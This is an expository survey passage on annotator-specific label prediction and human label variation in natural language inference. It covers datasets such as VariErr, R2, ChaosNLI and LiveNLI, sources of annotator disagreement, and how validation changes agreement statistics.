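# Predicting Individual Annotators' Labels in Natural Language Inference: VariErr, R2 and Learning Who Said What

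## What it means to predict who gave which label

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true, makes it false, or leaves it undecided. The labels for these are entailment, contradiction and neutral, respectively. Researchers use the task to train and test language models, and they pay people, called annotators, to label the sentence pairs. MultiNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, holds 433,000 such pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

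In annotator-specific prediction, a model receives a sentence pair and the identity of one annotator (in practice a number) and has to predict the label that person gave. Annotators often disagree about a pair, and the usual remedy is to keep only the most common label.

### Three targets from four labels

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a public competition on common data, about learning from disagreement. One example in the paper pairs the premise "yeah i can believe that" with the hypothesis "I agree with what you said." Of the four people who judged it, annotators 1 and 4 chose entailment, and annotators 2 and 3 chose neutral. Entailment is plausible because a person who can believe a claim has more or less accepted it, which is close to agreeing. Neutral is also plausible, because finding a claim believable is a little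 less than agreeing with it, and it isn't clear from the premise that "that" refers to something the other speaker said.

A researcher who wants to train a model on this item can make three different targets out of the same four labels.

| Target | Value for this item |
|---|---|
| Majority label | none (entailment and neutral have two votes each) |
| Soft label | entailment 0.5, neutral 0.5, contradiction 0 |
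| Annotator-specific labels | 1: entailment, 2: neutral, 3: neutral, 4: entailment |

When there is a tie, the majority label is undefined unless a further rule breaks it. The soft label is the share of annotators who chose each answer. If annotator a gave the label y_a, the soft value of a label y is the number of annotators with y_a = y, divided by the total number of annotators, n. Both the majority label and the soft label can be computed from the annotator-specific labels, but not the other way around. A soft-label model estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given item x. An annotator-specific model also takes the annotator as input and estimates p(y | x, a).

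(There is a complication in this dataset. Its annotators could give an item more than one label, so the competition stored a separate yes-or-no distribution for each of the three labels, and the "yes" shares can add up to more than one. Here each person gave exactly one label and nothing changes.)

A constructed example shows how much information soft labels lose. Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan label two datasets, each with 100 items on which they split evenly between entailment and neutral. In the first dataset, Cleo and Dan always answer neutral. In the second, a random pair answers neutral on each item. The soft labels are 0.5 entailment and 0.5 neutral for all 200 items, so a model trained on them can't learn this difference.

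An annotator-specific model can predict all four people's labels correctly in the first dataset once it recognises that an item splits the group. In the second, it can't do better than chance on who chose which label, however large it is or however long it trains, because neither the text nor the annotator's name carries any information about that. The difference shows up in how often two people agree. In the first dataset, Cleo and Dan agree on every split item, and Ana and Cleo agree on none. In the second, every pair agrees on about a third of the split items, because four people can divide two against two in six ways and any given pair is on the same side in two of them. Real annotators presumably fall somewhere in between, and their regularities may depend on the item. For example, Cleo might answer neutral only where the hypothesis adds a detail that the premise lacks. A model could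 learn that too, if the data record which labels are Cleo's.

### Variation, error and whose truth

Annotators' labels sometimes differ because of mistakes, which Plank (2022) attributes to causes such as slips of attention. Her paper, *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences, which arise because an item is ambiguous, an annotator is unsure, people really do disagree, or more than one answer is correct. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be correct.

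That is clear in concept but hard to apply, because a label doesn't show the reason behind it. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates valid from invalid reasons by having annotators write an explanation for every label they give and later judge all the explanations, including their own. A label on an item counts as an annotation error if nobody who gave it upheld their own explanation for it.

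One of their items shows how strict this definition is. In the premise, newspaper preprints cost perhaps as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two annotators answered neutral because a low price doesn't establish the highest one, and everyone accepted that reasoning. One answered entailment, and on review all four rejected the explanation. The fourth answered contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, though two colleagues found that it made sense. Contradiction still counts as an error here because the definition uses only the verdict of the person who wrote the explanation. That seems right if the question is what that person really judged, and less obviously right if the question is what a reasonable person could judge. The definition also applies to the label rather than the person, so if two people answer contradiction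 and only one stands by it, contradiction remains a valid label for the item and the other person's withdrawn judgement isn't marked. Predicting individuals' labels therefore requires looking at each person's verdict on their own explanation.

Whether a label is an error depends partly on whether the item has a single right answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two possibilities as measurement models. In the first, item j has one true value μ_j, and three kinds of error can move a judgement away from it: the item's difficulty for everybody (β_j), annotator i's standing tendency (ρ_i), and passing noise such as tiredness (σ). In the second, each annotator has their own truth, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how annotator i reads item j. The same three kinds of error remain, but they are now departures from what that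 annotator means by the label. At least two of the four people who labelled "yeah i can believe that" were wrong if it has one true label, but possibly none were if each person has their own.

The choice of what counts as an error changes what the same data seem to show. Chew and colleagues analysed the VariErr labels under two definitions, first counting any label that departed from the consensus as an error, then any label that its own writer later rejected. Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a consensus error, but only 0.68 times the odds of a self-rejected label. On the whole, people did not take back their judgements on the items where others disagreed with them. The ninefold figure overstates the link between ambiguity and departures from consensus, because the ambiguity measure was itself derived from the pattern of annotations, so some of the link is built in.

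One can try to predict individuals without believing in a truth for each annotator. In the first model, the standing tendency ρ_i is an error, but it is perfectly predictable. Cleo and Dan may have a stricter notion of what follows from a sentence, or they may just overuse the neutral button, and a model that learns their habit will predict their labels equally well either way. Similarly, Chew and colleagues point out that two annotators who keep agreeing with each other might share a shortcut, such as giving too much weight to words that occur in both sentences, or might have learned from the same training examples. Good prediction shows that a difference between annotators is regular, but not whether it is legitimate.

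### From error rates to individual doctors

The first people to model individual labellers assumed that each item has a single true label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where several observers may record the same thing differently and nobody knows the patient's true response. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model gives each observer a table with the probability of each recorded value given each true value, and gives each true value a prevalence, meaning how common it is. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the vote shares, and uses it to estimate the tables and prevalences. It then revises the guess by weighting each possible truth by its prevalence times the probability of all the observers' answers if it were the truth.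 It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

Such a model can resolve the tied item, which a vote cannot. Suppose that only entailment and neutral are possible and that they are equally common. Suppose also, using invented rates, that annotators 1 and 4 are right 90% of the time whichever label is true, while annotators 2 and 3 answer neutral on 90% of neutral items but also on 60% of entailment items. The observed labels then have probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.2916 if the truth is entailment and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081 if it is neutral. This gives entailment a probability of 97%, because a "neutral" from someone who overuses neutral is weak evidence. The model treats the annotators only as sources of evidence with known error rates, and its output is a single answer for the item.

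In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) went further and trained a neural network to predict individual labellers. The labellers were doctors who graded photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The doctors agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again later repeated the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. Nobody can expect to predict a person's labels much more accurately than that person repeats them. The paper's case for modelling doctors separately was that a training example constrains a network more when the desired output takes more information to specify, and a list of who gave which grade takes more information to specify than an average.

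Of the 54 doctors who had graded the training and validation images, 30 had graded at least 1,000 each. The network had one output for each of these 30 and one for all the others pooled together, and all 31 outputs shared the layers below them. During training, each image corrected only the outputs for doctors who had graded it. For a new image, the network predicted all 31 opinions and averaged them. In a second stage, the researchers froze these predictions and learned a weight for each doctor, so that less reliable doctors counted for less. To learn the weights, they used the modelled opinions of doctors who had not graded an image to predict the grades of those who had.

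A network trained on the doctors' average opinion assigned the wrong one of five grades to 23.83% of 3,547 test images. Predicting each doctor's grade separately and then averaging cut the error to 21.86%, and using the learned weights cut it to 20.58%. Letting the weights vary from image to image gave no further gain. A method in the tradition of Dawid and Skene estimated the doctors' reliabilities, corrected the labels accordingly, and then trained the ordinary network on the result. Its error was 23.74%, barely better than that of the network trained on the average opinion. On these data, keeping the individual opinions as targets reduced error much more than using them to correct a single target before training.

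But Guan and colleagues still scored their networks against a shared truth. The test grades came from three retina specialists who discussed each disputed image until they agreed. Annotator-specific prediction is instead scored on how well each output matches the labels of its own annotator.

### Why anyone would want this, and on which data

One use of predicting individual annotators' labels is to get more annotations than people have time to write. To help build larger collections of explained judgements, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, train language models to produce the label and explanation that a particular annotator would have given. These models can also help researchers study disagreement, since the information a model needs to tell two annotators apart is a clue to how they differ. Chen and colleagues want such models used for analysis,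 not for impersonating people. They say that annotators should stay anonymous and give consent, and that nobody should use the models to infer private attributes or to replace human judgement where the stakes are high. A more basic limit is that a model can imitate only people whose past labels it has, and in LeWiDi-2025 every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data.

A system can also produce a soft label by predicting each annotator's label and counting the results. The top three teams on soft labels in LeWiDi-2025 all did this. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotator behaviour helps prediction overall. That is plausible, but the teams differed in many other ways, so the competition didn't isolate the effect of this choice. On the NLI data, one team predicted the distribution directly from how 128 machine-written explanations per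 item clustered, and tied for first place.

Most work on explained, annotator-specific judgements uses two datasets that are easy to confuse, VariErr and R2. VariErr is an NLI dataset of 500 items drawn from MultiNLI. R2 is a paraphrase dataset, not an NLI one, and contains 500 pairs of questions. Annotators scored each pair from -5 to 5 for how closely the questions paraphrase each other. R2 is unrelated to VariErr, not its second round, and LeWiDi-2025 calls it Par. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" the four scores were -1, -3, 5 and 4. Their mean is 1.25, close to the "uncertain" middle of the scale, although none of the four annotators chose the middle.

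Researchers study VariErr and R2 together because they share a rare design, in which the same four people annotated the whole collection and explained their decisions. Chen and colleagues needed data with persistent annotator identities, repeated answers to shared items, individual decisions and a written explanation for each decision, and they note that public data with all of these are scarce. R2 therefore serves as a second test of whether a method can learn one person's habits. Its evidence about inference is indirect, because paraphrase holds in both directions while entailment only has to hold in one. R2's eleven-point scale also allows a prediction to be nearly right, whereas predicting "neutral" instead of "entailment" is simply wrong.

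## Why annotators label the same sentence pair differently

### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

If people disagreed about a sentence pair only because some made mistakes, asking more people would make one answer clearly the most common. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets. They asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, on a slider from -50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). They excluded 14 people whose ratings correlated unusually poorly with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

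Some people drag sliders to the ends, while others stay near the middle. To correct for this, the researchers rescaled each person's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs, replacing a rating r with (r − m)/s, where m is that person's mean in the batch and s is the standard deviation. For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, which we would expect if there were one true value and people missed it by varying amounts. The second could combine several bell curves if that fit the ratings better.

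One curve was enough to fit the ratings for most pairs, so people broadly agreed on them. But for 20% of the pairs, a second curve carried more than a fifth of the weight, and people split into two groups. The answer for one such pair depends on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Where the single-curve and multi-curve models differed, the multi-curve model usually predicted the held-out ratings better.

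Because the ratings were rescaled, the camps can't just be annotators who use the slider differently. But the rescaling also removes the simplest stable difference between annotators, a tendency to rate everything high, which would help predict individuals' ratings.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagree because they fill in missing context differently, and found that disagreement increased with context. The variance of the rescaled ratings was 0.34 for pairs of single words, 0.41 for pairs of sentences, and 0.56 for a sentence preceded by a paragraph. They acknowledge that some of the increase may be because paragraphs are more tiring to read. However, tiredness should scatter the ratings without splitting them into separate groups, and the evidence for such groups was about as strong with paragraphs as with sentences.

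Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the usual three labels but collected 100 judgments per item. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 1,514 items from SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and 1,599 from MultiNLI. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, so ChaosNLI is good evidence about the patterns of disagreement but not about how common it is. Since they couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the work, they tested workers on items with an obvious answer. About 40% failed the entry test. For those who passed, one item in ten was a hidden check, and anyone whose accuracy on these fell below 75% had to stop.

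Some of the disagreement came from asking only five people. Three of the original five annotators concluded that a woman wearing headphones on a bench "is listening to music", but 93 of the 100 new annotators answered neutral. The most common label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MultiNLI items. Other items remained split, such as one that paired a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise with the hypothesis "The person is falling to safety with the parachute", for which 50 people answered entailment and 50 answered neutral.

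Nie and colleagues then had a different group of 100 people label 200 items from each source. They compared the two groups' soft labels using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The average distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MultiNLI, whereas assigning each label a probability of one third gave 0.38 and 0.30.

So an item's soft label is repeatable, at least among workers recruited this way, but each individual's labels may not be. As with Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, the same split can come from fixed habits or from chance, and collecting more anonymous labels doesn't help determine which.

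### Ten sources of disagreement

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) looked for causes of disagreement in 450 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI and in 60 more on which no label had won a majority of the original five votes. They found ten sources of disagreement and grouped them by whether they arose from the sentences, the instructions or the annotators. The counts below are for the 450 items with 100 labels each, and an item can have more than one source.

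| Class | Source | What people can differ over | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in Sentence Meaning | Lexical | what a word covers | 124 |
| | Implicature | whether "some" suggests "not all", and similar hints | 24 |
| | Presupposition | whether to count what the premise takes for granted | 12 |
| | Probabilistic Enrichment | whether a likely conclusion counts as true | 165 |
| | Imperfection | what a typo or fragment means | 22 |
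| Underspecification in Guidelines | Coreference | whether both sentences are about the same people or events | 75 |
| | Temporal Reference | at what time the hypothesis has to hold | 12 |
| | Interrogative Hypothesis | what it means for a question to be true | 15 |
| Annotator Behavior | Accommodating Minimally Added Content | whether a small extra detail matters | 51 |
| | High Overlap | whether shared wording is enough | 8 |

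In one example of uncertain sentence meaning, the premise is a complaint that a venue is not large enough and that about 40,000 people had to squeeze in, and the hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction. The speaker clearly thinks the venue is small, but 40,000 is a lot of people, and it is unclear from the sentence which standard of "many" applies.

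Some disagreement arises because the guidelines leave the task unclear, even when the sentences are clear. In one premise, Jahangir's wife Nur Jahan builds something for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. In the hypothesis, Jahangir served as Prime Minister. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same office at the same time, but neutral if the two men could have held the post in turn. The instructions didn't cover this, and the vote was 45 neutral, 31 contradiction and 24 entailment. Neither reading supports entailment, so the annotators who chose it may have relied on the overlap in wording.

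The third class covers how annotators treat details. One hypothesis restated a premise about empty hospital beds and added "said the report" at the end. Although the premise mentions no report, 97 of 100 people answered entailment. Only 7 did so when a hypothesis about hiring windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv added "all year round", and 32 did when "current history" became "current American history". Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people are more likely to overlook an addition the further it is from the main point of the sentence.

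Annotators often agree despite these potential sources of disagreement. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label on about a quarter of the items with a small added detail, and on 18% of the lexical ones.

### Which differences could belong to the person

The taxonomy describes items, so it doesn't show whether an annotator resolves the same kind of uncertainty the same way each time. But personal habits can influence the label much more for some sources of disagreement than for others.

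Probabilistic Enrichment, the most common source of disagreement, may well reflect consistent differences between annotators. In one item, a speaker calls something absurd and Sir James nods. The hypothesis is that Sir James thinks it's absurd. Of 100 people, 63 answered entailment and 35 neutral. Suppose everyone puts the probability at 0.8, and person a answers entailment whenever the probability p(x) of hypothesis x is at least a personal threshold t_a. If Ana's threshold is 0.7 and Cleo's is 0.95, Ana answers entailment and Cleo neutral. If their thresholds stay fixed and they judge probabilities alike, Ana will also answer entailment on every item of this kind where Cleo does. A model could learn this pattern from a modest number of examples.

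Gaps in the guidelines can also lead to habits, because annotators have to fill them with their own rules. Jiang and de Marneffe point out that the task doesn't define when one question contradicts another. Given "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people answered neutral and 40 answered contradiction. Someone who decides that unrelated questions contradict each other may well apply that rule to the next pair of questions. Similarly, some people probably check every added detail, while others ignore small ones.

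Lexical differences are harder to use for prediction, even when they are stable. A person may always think that 40,000 is many, but this helps predict their labels only if the question comes up again, which it may not in a dataset of a few hundred items. Imperfect sentences are the clearest case of items that are hard for everyone. One premise is little more than "profit rather". People have no obvious personal style of reading it, and 90 people chose neutral.

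Jiang and de Marneffe also distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about what a sentence means. In the Sir James example, the share of entailment labels might resemble each person's own degree of belief. It can't do so when the hypothesis is true after a product's release but uncertain before it, because readers may each be quite sure of their answer and be thinking of different times. A soft label looks the same in both cases, which is one reason to ask annotators to explain their labels.

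### When annotators explain their labels

In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked 48 native English speakers to label 122 MultiNLI items and explain the labels they chose. At least ten people labeled each item. The resulting dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations. In many earlier datasets, people explained a label that someone else had already assigned, so their explanations couldn't show why anyone would disagree with it.

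Even the 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed left room for disagreement. One premise mentions that some wax models are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators had all chosen neutral. In LiveNLI, entailment made up 23% of the labels, and one person reasonably argued that museums generally draw crowds. The researchers found only six responses, on three items, in which the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the text.

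The explanations also revealed a source of disagreement that was missing from the taxonomy. Annotators may differ on which question a sentence is meant to answer, which linguists call the "question under discussion". In one item, the premise is that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos about air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following due to this stance. Some annotators judged whether the following is large, while others took that for granted and judged whether the stance is the reason for it. Jiang and colleagues found this split in 28 of the 122 items.

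They replaced both sources in the Annotator Behavior class with the new category. On this view, someone who answers entailment despite "said the report" may have judged that the beds mattered and the report didn't, rather than being careless. Such a preference could be as stable as carelessness and easier to defend.

One of the researchers also used each item's explanations to assign it sources of disagreement, which often differed from those the linguists had proposed from the sentences. Agreement between the two sets of sources was 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while two linguists working from the sentences had reached 0.69. Part of the gap must come from the changed categories, but it is still a reason to be careful about guessing from a sentence why people disagreed about it.

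People also gave the same label for different reasons in 16 cases, about 13% of the items. Jiang and colleagues call this within-label variation. In one premise a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer, which seems to assume that the two sentences must be about the same season. Another chose it because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. These two people agree here, but the same ways of reading could lead them to different labels on another item.

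### Sorting the reasons into categories

To compare reasons across many items, researchers need categories for them. *LiTEx* (2025) proposed eight. Six cover explanations that stay within the text:

- Coreference: two phrases refer to the same person or thing.
- Syntactic: one sentence rewords the other.
- Semantic: the explanation compares the meanings of words.
- Pragmatic: it draws out something that a sentence implies or presupposes.
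- Absence of Mention: the premise doesn't mention something in the hypothesis.
- Logical Structure Conflict: the two sentences clash logically, for instance over numbers or words like "only".

The other two categories cover knowledge of the world. Factual Knowledge is for everyday facts, such as fire being hot, and Inferential Knowledge is for norms, customs and likely causes. The distinctions between categories can be fine. For example, "Tall and short are not the same" counts as Semantic, while the remark that a man can't be both at once counts as a logical conflict. Still, two people who independently sorted 201 explanations agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.86.

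The e-SNLI dataset has three explanations per item for one fixed label. Under the scheme, these explanations fell into more than one category for 61% of the 1,002 items examined. That is far above the 13% in LiveNLI, but the figures are not directly comparable because Jiang and colleagues counted only very different explanations, while the 61% includes any difference in category.

e-SNLI doesn't record who wrote what. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, therefore applied the categories to LiveNLI and VariErr, where it is possible to follow individuals. The table gives percentages for the four VariErr annotators, with the four most common or most variable categories on the right.

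| Annotator | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Absence of Mention | Semantic | Inferential Knowledge | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 52 | 19 | 44 | 24 | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | 30 | 56 | 14 | 38 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 59 | 20 | 28 | 24 | 30 | 3 |
| 3 | 31 | 44 | 25 | 33 | 29 | 12 | 6 |

All four judged the same collection, so these gaps don't come from some people having received harder items. Annotator 2 chose neutral most often, yet pointed to missing information least often. At least 31 of annotator 2's 59 percentage points of neutral labels must therefore have had some other kind of reason, compared with at least 8 of 52 for annotator 0. Two people who both favour neutral can thus get there in different ways. (The paper also describes annotator 3 as relying more on world knowledge. The percentages don't really bear this out, since the two knowledge categories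 together make up 15% of annotator 3's explanations, 20% of annotator 1's and 33% of annotator 2's.)

The differences in LiveNLI were larger. Hong and colleagues picked the four annotators with the most items in common (115). One of them used Inferential Knowledge in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. The share of neutral labels ranged from 26% to 52% across the four.

Annotators' reasons are only loosely connected to their labels. When all four VariErr annotators agreed on a label, 76% of the pairs of explanations fell into the same category, and when they chose three different labels, 50% still did. Hong and colleagues also found that two annotators who gave the same kind of reason tended to choose the same label, while two who chose the same label more often differed in their reasons, and they conclude that people vary more in reasoning than in labelling. Some of this follows from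 the category scheme. Saying that the premise doesn't mention something is most naturally a reason to answer neutral, so two annotators who both give that kind of reason are likely to choose the same label.

Occasionally, annotators read a sentence pair the same way but label it differently. In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators noted that the premise doesn't settle this, but one answered neutral and the other answered contradiction, explaining that "It was not stated that the hunches were unrealistic." They seem to disagree only about what the label means. If the second annotator regularly treats unsupported claims as false, a model could learn to predict this, but one item can't show whether it was a habit or a mistake.

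Similarly, the overall percentages show that annotators differ on average over a few hundred items, but not that they differ consistently from one item to the next. Checking that requires statistical tests.

### How much the logical form of a sentence explains

The causes discussed so far have to be identified by someone reading the sentences or the explanations. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested a cause that a program can detect without the labels. "Some dogs bark" stays true if "dogs" is replaced with the more general "animals", and linguists call such a position upward monotone. "No dogs bark" works the other way. It implies that no puppies bark, but not that no animals bark. "Most dogs bark" implies neither that most animals bark nor that most puppies bark. People who only check whether the hypothesis is a more general version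 of the premise will be right about "some" and wrong about "no", so annotators might disagree on sentences like "No dogs bark".

Choi's program sorted the hypotheses of all 3,113 ChaosNLI items into 2,558 with only upward positions and 555 others. The measure of disagreement was entropy, H = −Σ p_y log₂ p_y, where p_y is the share of annotators who chose label y. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.585 when the three labels are equally common.

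Annotators did disagree less about the upward hypotheses. Choi reports a Cliff's δ of −0.284. This is the probability that a random upward item has the higher entropy minus the probability that it has the lower, so the upward item had the lower entropy in about 64% of random pairs, counting ties as half. The effect is small and may be even smaller than this, because SNLI items are mostly upward and cause less disagreement anyway. Within MultiNLI alone, the contrast between upward and downward hypotheses was only −0.110. A hand check of 300 hypotheses also showed that about 11% of those the program had put in the "other" group were really upward. If such errors fell on the items with the most disagreement, the difference could become negligible. Choi had committed in advance to weakening the claim in that case, and did so.

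For individual items, logical form explained very little. The type of hypothesis explained 3.3% to 3.6% of the variance in entropy, and a model with 20 formal features of both sentences explained 5%. Given one item with above-median disagreement and one with below-median disagreement, such features identified the one with more disagreement about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On 498 items that are also in VariErr, Choi found no detectable difference in the kinds of reasons people gave, or in the share of labels that count as errors under VariErr's validity judgements.

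The other 95% most likely comes from other properties of the items, such as how much they depend on world knowledge, rather than from annotators' personal habits. Each item's entropy summarizes 100 people's labels in a single number, and a large pool of workers labelled all the items, so personal habits are unlikely to explain why one item has higher entropy than another. Choi's result is compatible with large stable differences between people on these items, or with none.

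### How many items each person labelled

The same problem affects most of this research: it has many people per item but few items per person.

| Collection | Items | People | Average items per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | 496 | 509 before filtering | about 50 |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | 1,514 | 1,639 | about 92 |
| ChaosNLI, MultiNLI part | 1,599 | 1,744 | about 92 |
| LiveNLI | 122 | 48 | 29 |
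| VariErr | 500 | 4 | 500 |

Comparing two annotators requires items that both have labelled. If ChaosNLI's 1,599 MultiNLI items were assigned to workers at random, two workers who each labelled the average of 92 items would share only about five (92 × 92 / 1,599). They might agree on four of those five because they interpret sentences similarly, or because the items were easy. Jiang and de Marneffe point out a more basic obstacle, that datasets are often released without a record of who gave which label.

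In VariErr, any two annotators can be compared on the whole collection. But there are only four annotators, so even a clear habit in one of them may be rare or absent in everyone else.

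## How VariErr and R2 were made and which labels to train on

### Two rounds of annotation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr from 500 items drawn at random from the MultiNLI part of ChaosNLI. The original annotators had already disagreed on these items, so disagreement is much more common in VariErr than in NLI data generally. Three master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author each annotated all 500. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) lists the annotators as three Chinese students in their twenties and a German postdoc. Presumably none is a native English speaker, and this occasionally affects the labels. For example, one annotator chose contradiction for an item because "Savor means to understand. Not to enjoy", and later took this back.

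In the first round, between August and November 2023, annotators could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This let them record different readings of the same sentence. For example, one premise describes an avenue that runs less than three blocks to the sea, and the hypothesis is "The sea isn't even three blocks away." Annotator 4 gave one label for the reading that the sea is closer than three blocks and another for the reading that it is farther. Annotators could also answer "I don't know" if no label seemed suitable, which they did 331 times. The round produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs and took each person about 26 hours, or three minutes per item.

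At least a month after finishing the first round, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know". The 331 "I don't know" answers from the first round were left out. Each person judged all 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations, for a total of 7,732 judgements. This took about 15 hours per person, or less than half a minute per judgement.

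Weber-Genzel and colleagues hid annotators' names to reduce group dynamics. Annotators may still have recognised some of their own sentences, and they could read their colleagues' reasons before judging. So when an annotator took back a label, they may have noticed a mistake, or a colleague's argument may have changed their honest first reading.

### From raw labels to errors

In one item, the premise is that, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, some people made little effort to convert the locals to Christianity or expand their territory. The hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped convert the locals and so allowed them to expand their territory. The four annotators produced five pairs.

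| Annotator | Label | Explanation, shortened | Writer upheld it | At least two others upheld it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | entailment | the speaker does not understand | no | no |
| 1 | contradiction | little effort to convert or expand | yes | yes |
| 2 | contradiction | no attempt to expand | "I don't know" | yes |
| 3 | contradiction | no effort to convert or expand | yes | yes |
| 4 | contradiction | little effort, so no help | yes | yes |

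The explanation for entailment has nothing to do with either sentence, so it probably ended up there by accident. All four annotators rejected it, including annotator 1, the only person who had chosen entailment, so entailment counts as an error for this item. Contradiction is valid because at least one person who chose it upheld their own explanation.

Annotator 2's contradiction label is harder to classify. The explanation addresses the territory but not the conversions, which may be why annotator 2 was later unsure about it. Annotator 2 seems unlikely to have come to doubt the label itself. But in the second round, annotators judged each label and its explanation together, so a dataset of self-validated pairs still excludes this label.

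The table shows what each kind of validation leaves of the whole collection.

| | Before validation | Self-validated | Peer-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-explanation pairs | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| of these, entailment | 554 | 467 | 446 |
| of these, neutral | 977 | 916 | 859 |
| of these, contradiction | 402 | 329 | 296 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's α) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

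Annotators failed to uphold 221 of their own pairs, or 11.4%. The rate was 18% for contradiction and 16% for entailment, but only 6% for neutral, perhaps because it is hard to refute the claim that the premise leaves a question open.

There are fewer errors than withdrawn pairs. Counting each label once per item, the 500 items had 878 labels before validation and 749 afterwards, so 129 labels were errors. The other withdrawn pairs, up to 92 of them, had a label that a colleague upheld for the same item. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 188 items (37.6%). But 129 labels can't belong to 188 different items, so this figure must count every item with a withdrawn pair.

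### Why agreement rises when labels disappear

Krippendorff's α is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average distance between the labels that different people gave the same item, and D_e is the average distance expected if labels were assigned to items at random. Like Cohen's kappa, α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because annotators could choose several labels, the distance used for VariErr compares sets of labels and gives partial credit when, for example, one person chose entailment and another chose both entailment and neutral.

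Part of the rise from 0.35 to 0.69 comes from dropping labels, so the rise alone doesn't show that the annotators largely agree once their mistakes are gone. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo answer entailment and Dan answers contradiction. Three of the six possible pairs of people agree. If Dan withdraws the contradiction and has no other label for this item, all three remaining pairs agree, even though nobody has adopted anyone else's view.

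Deleting labels raises agreement when the deleted labels are mostly ones that few people chose, as they were here. The 129 erroneous labels had at most 221 explanations in total, or 1.7 each, whereas the average label had 2.2. Other deletions can leave agreement unchanged. If two people answer entailment and two answer neutral, a third of the pairs of people agree, and a third still agree after one of the neutral answers is deleted.

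Peer validation keeps a pair only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. This selects directly for agreement, so a high α afterwards is weak evidence of how far the annotators really agreed. To find out how much of the rise in α comes from removing bad labels, one could compare it with the rise after deleting equally rare labels at random. Variance models fitted to the validity judgements avoid this problem because they don't delete anything.

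### Raw, self-validated or peer-validated labels

A researcher who wants to predict individual annotators' labels has to decide which of these labels to treat as each person's answer. The three versions have almost nothing in common for one item, whose premise is that students of human misery can savor its sadness and whose hypothesis is that they will be delighted to see how sad it is.

| Version | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
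|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | neutral | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Self-validated | none | entailment | neutral | none |
| Peer-validated | neutral | none | none | none |

Annotator 4 withdrew the contradiction label that was based on the wrong meaning of "savor". Annotator 1 switched from neutral to entailment in the second round, rejecting both explanations for neutral and accepting annotator 2's explanation for entailment. None of the three versions records this.

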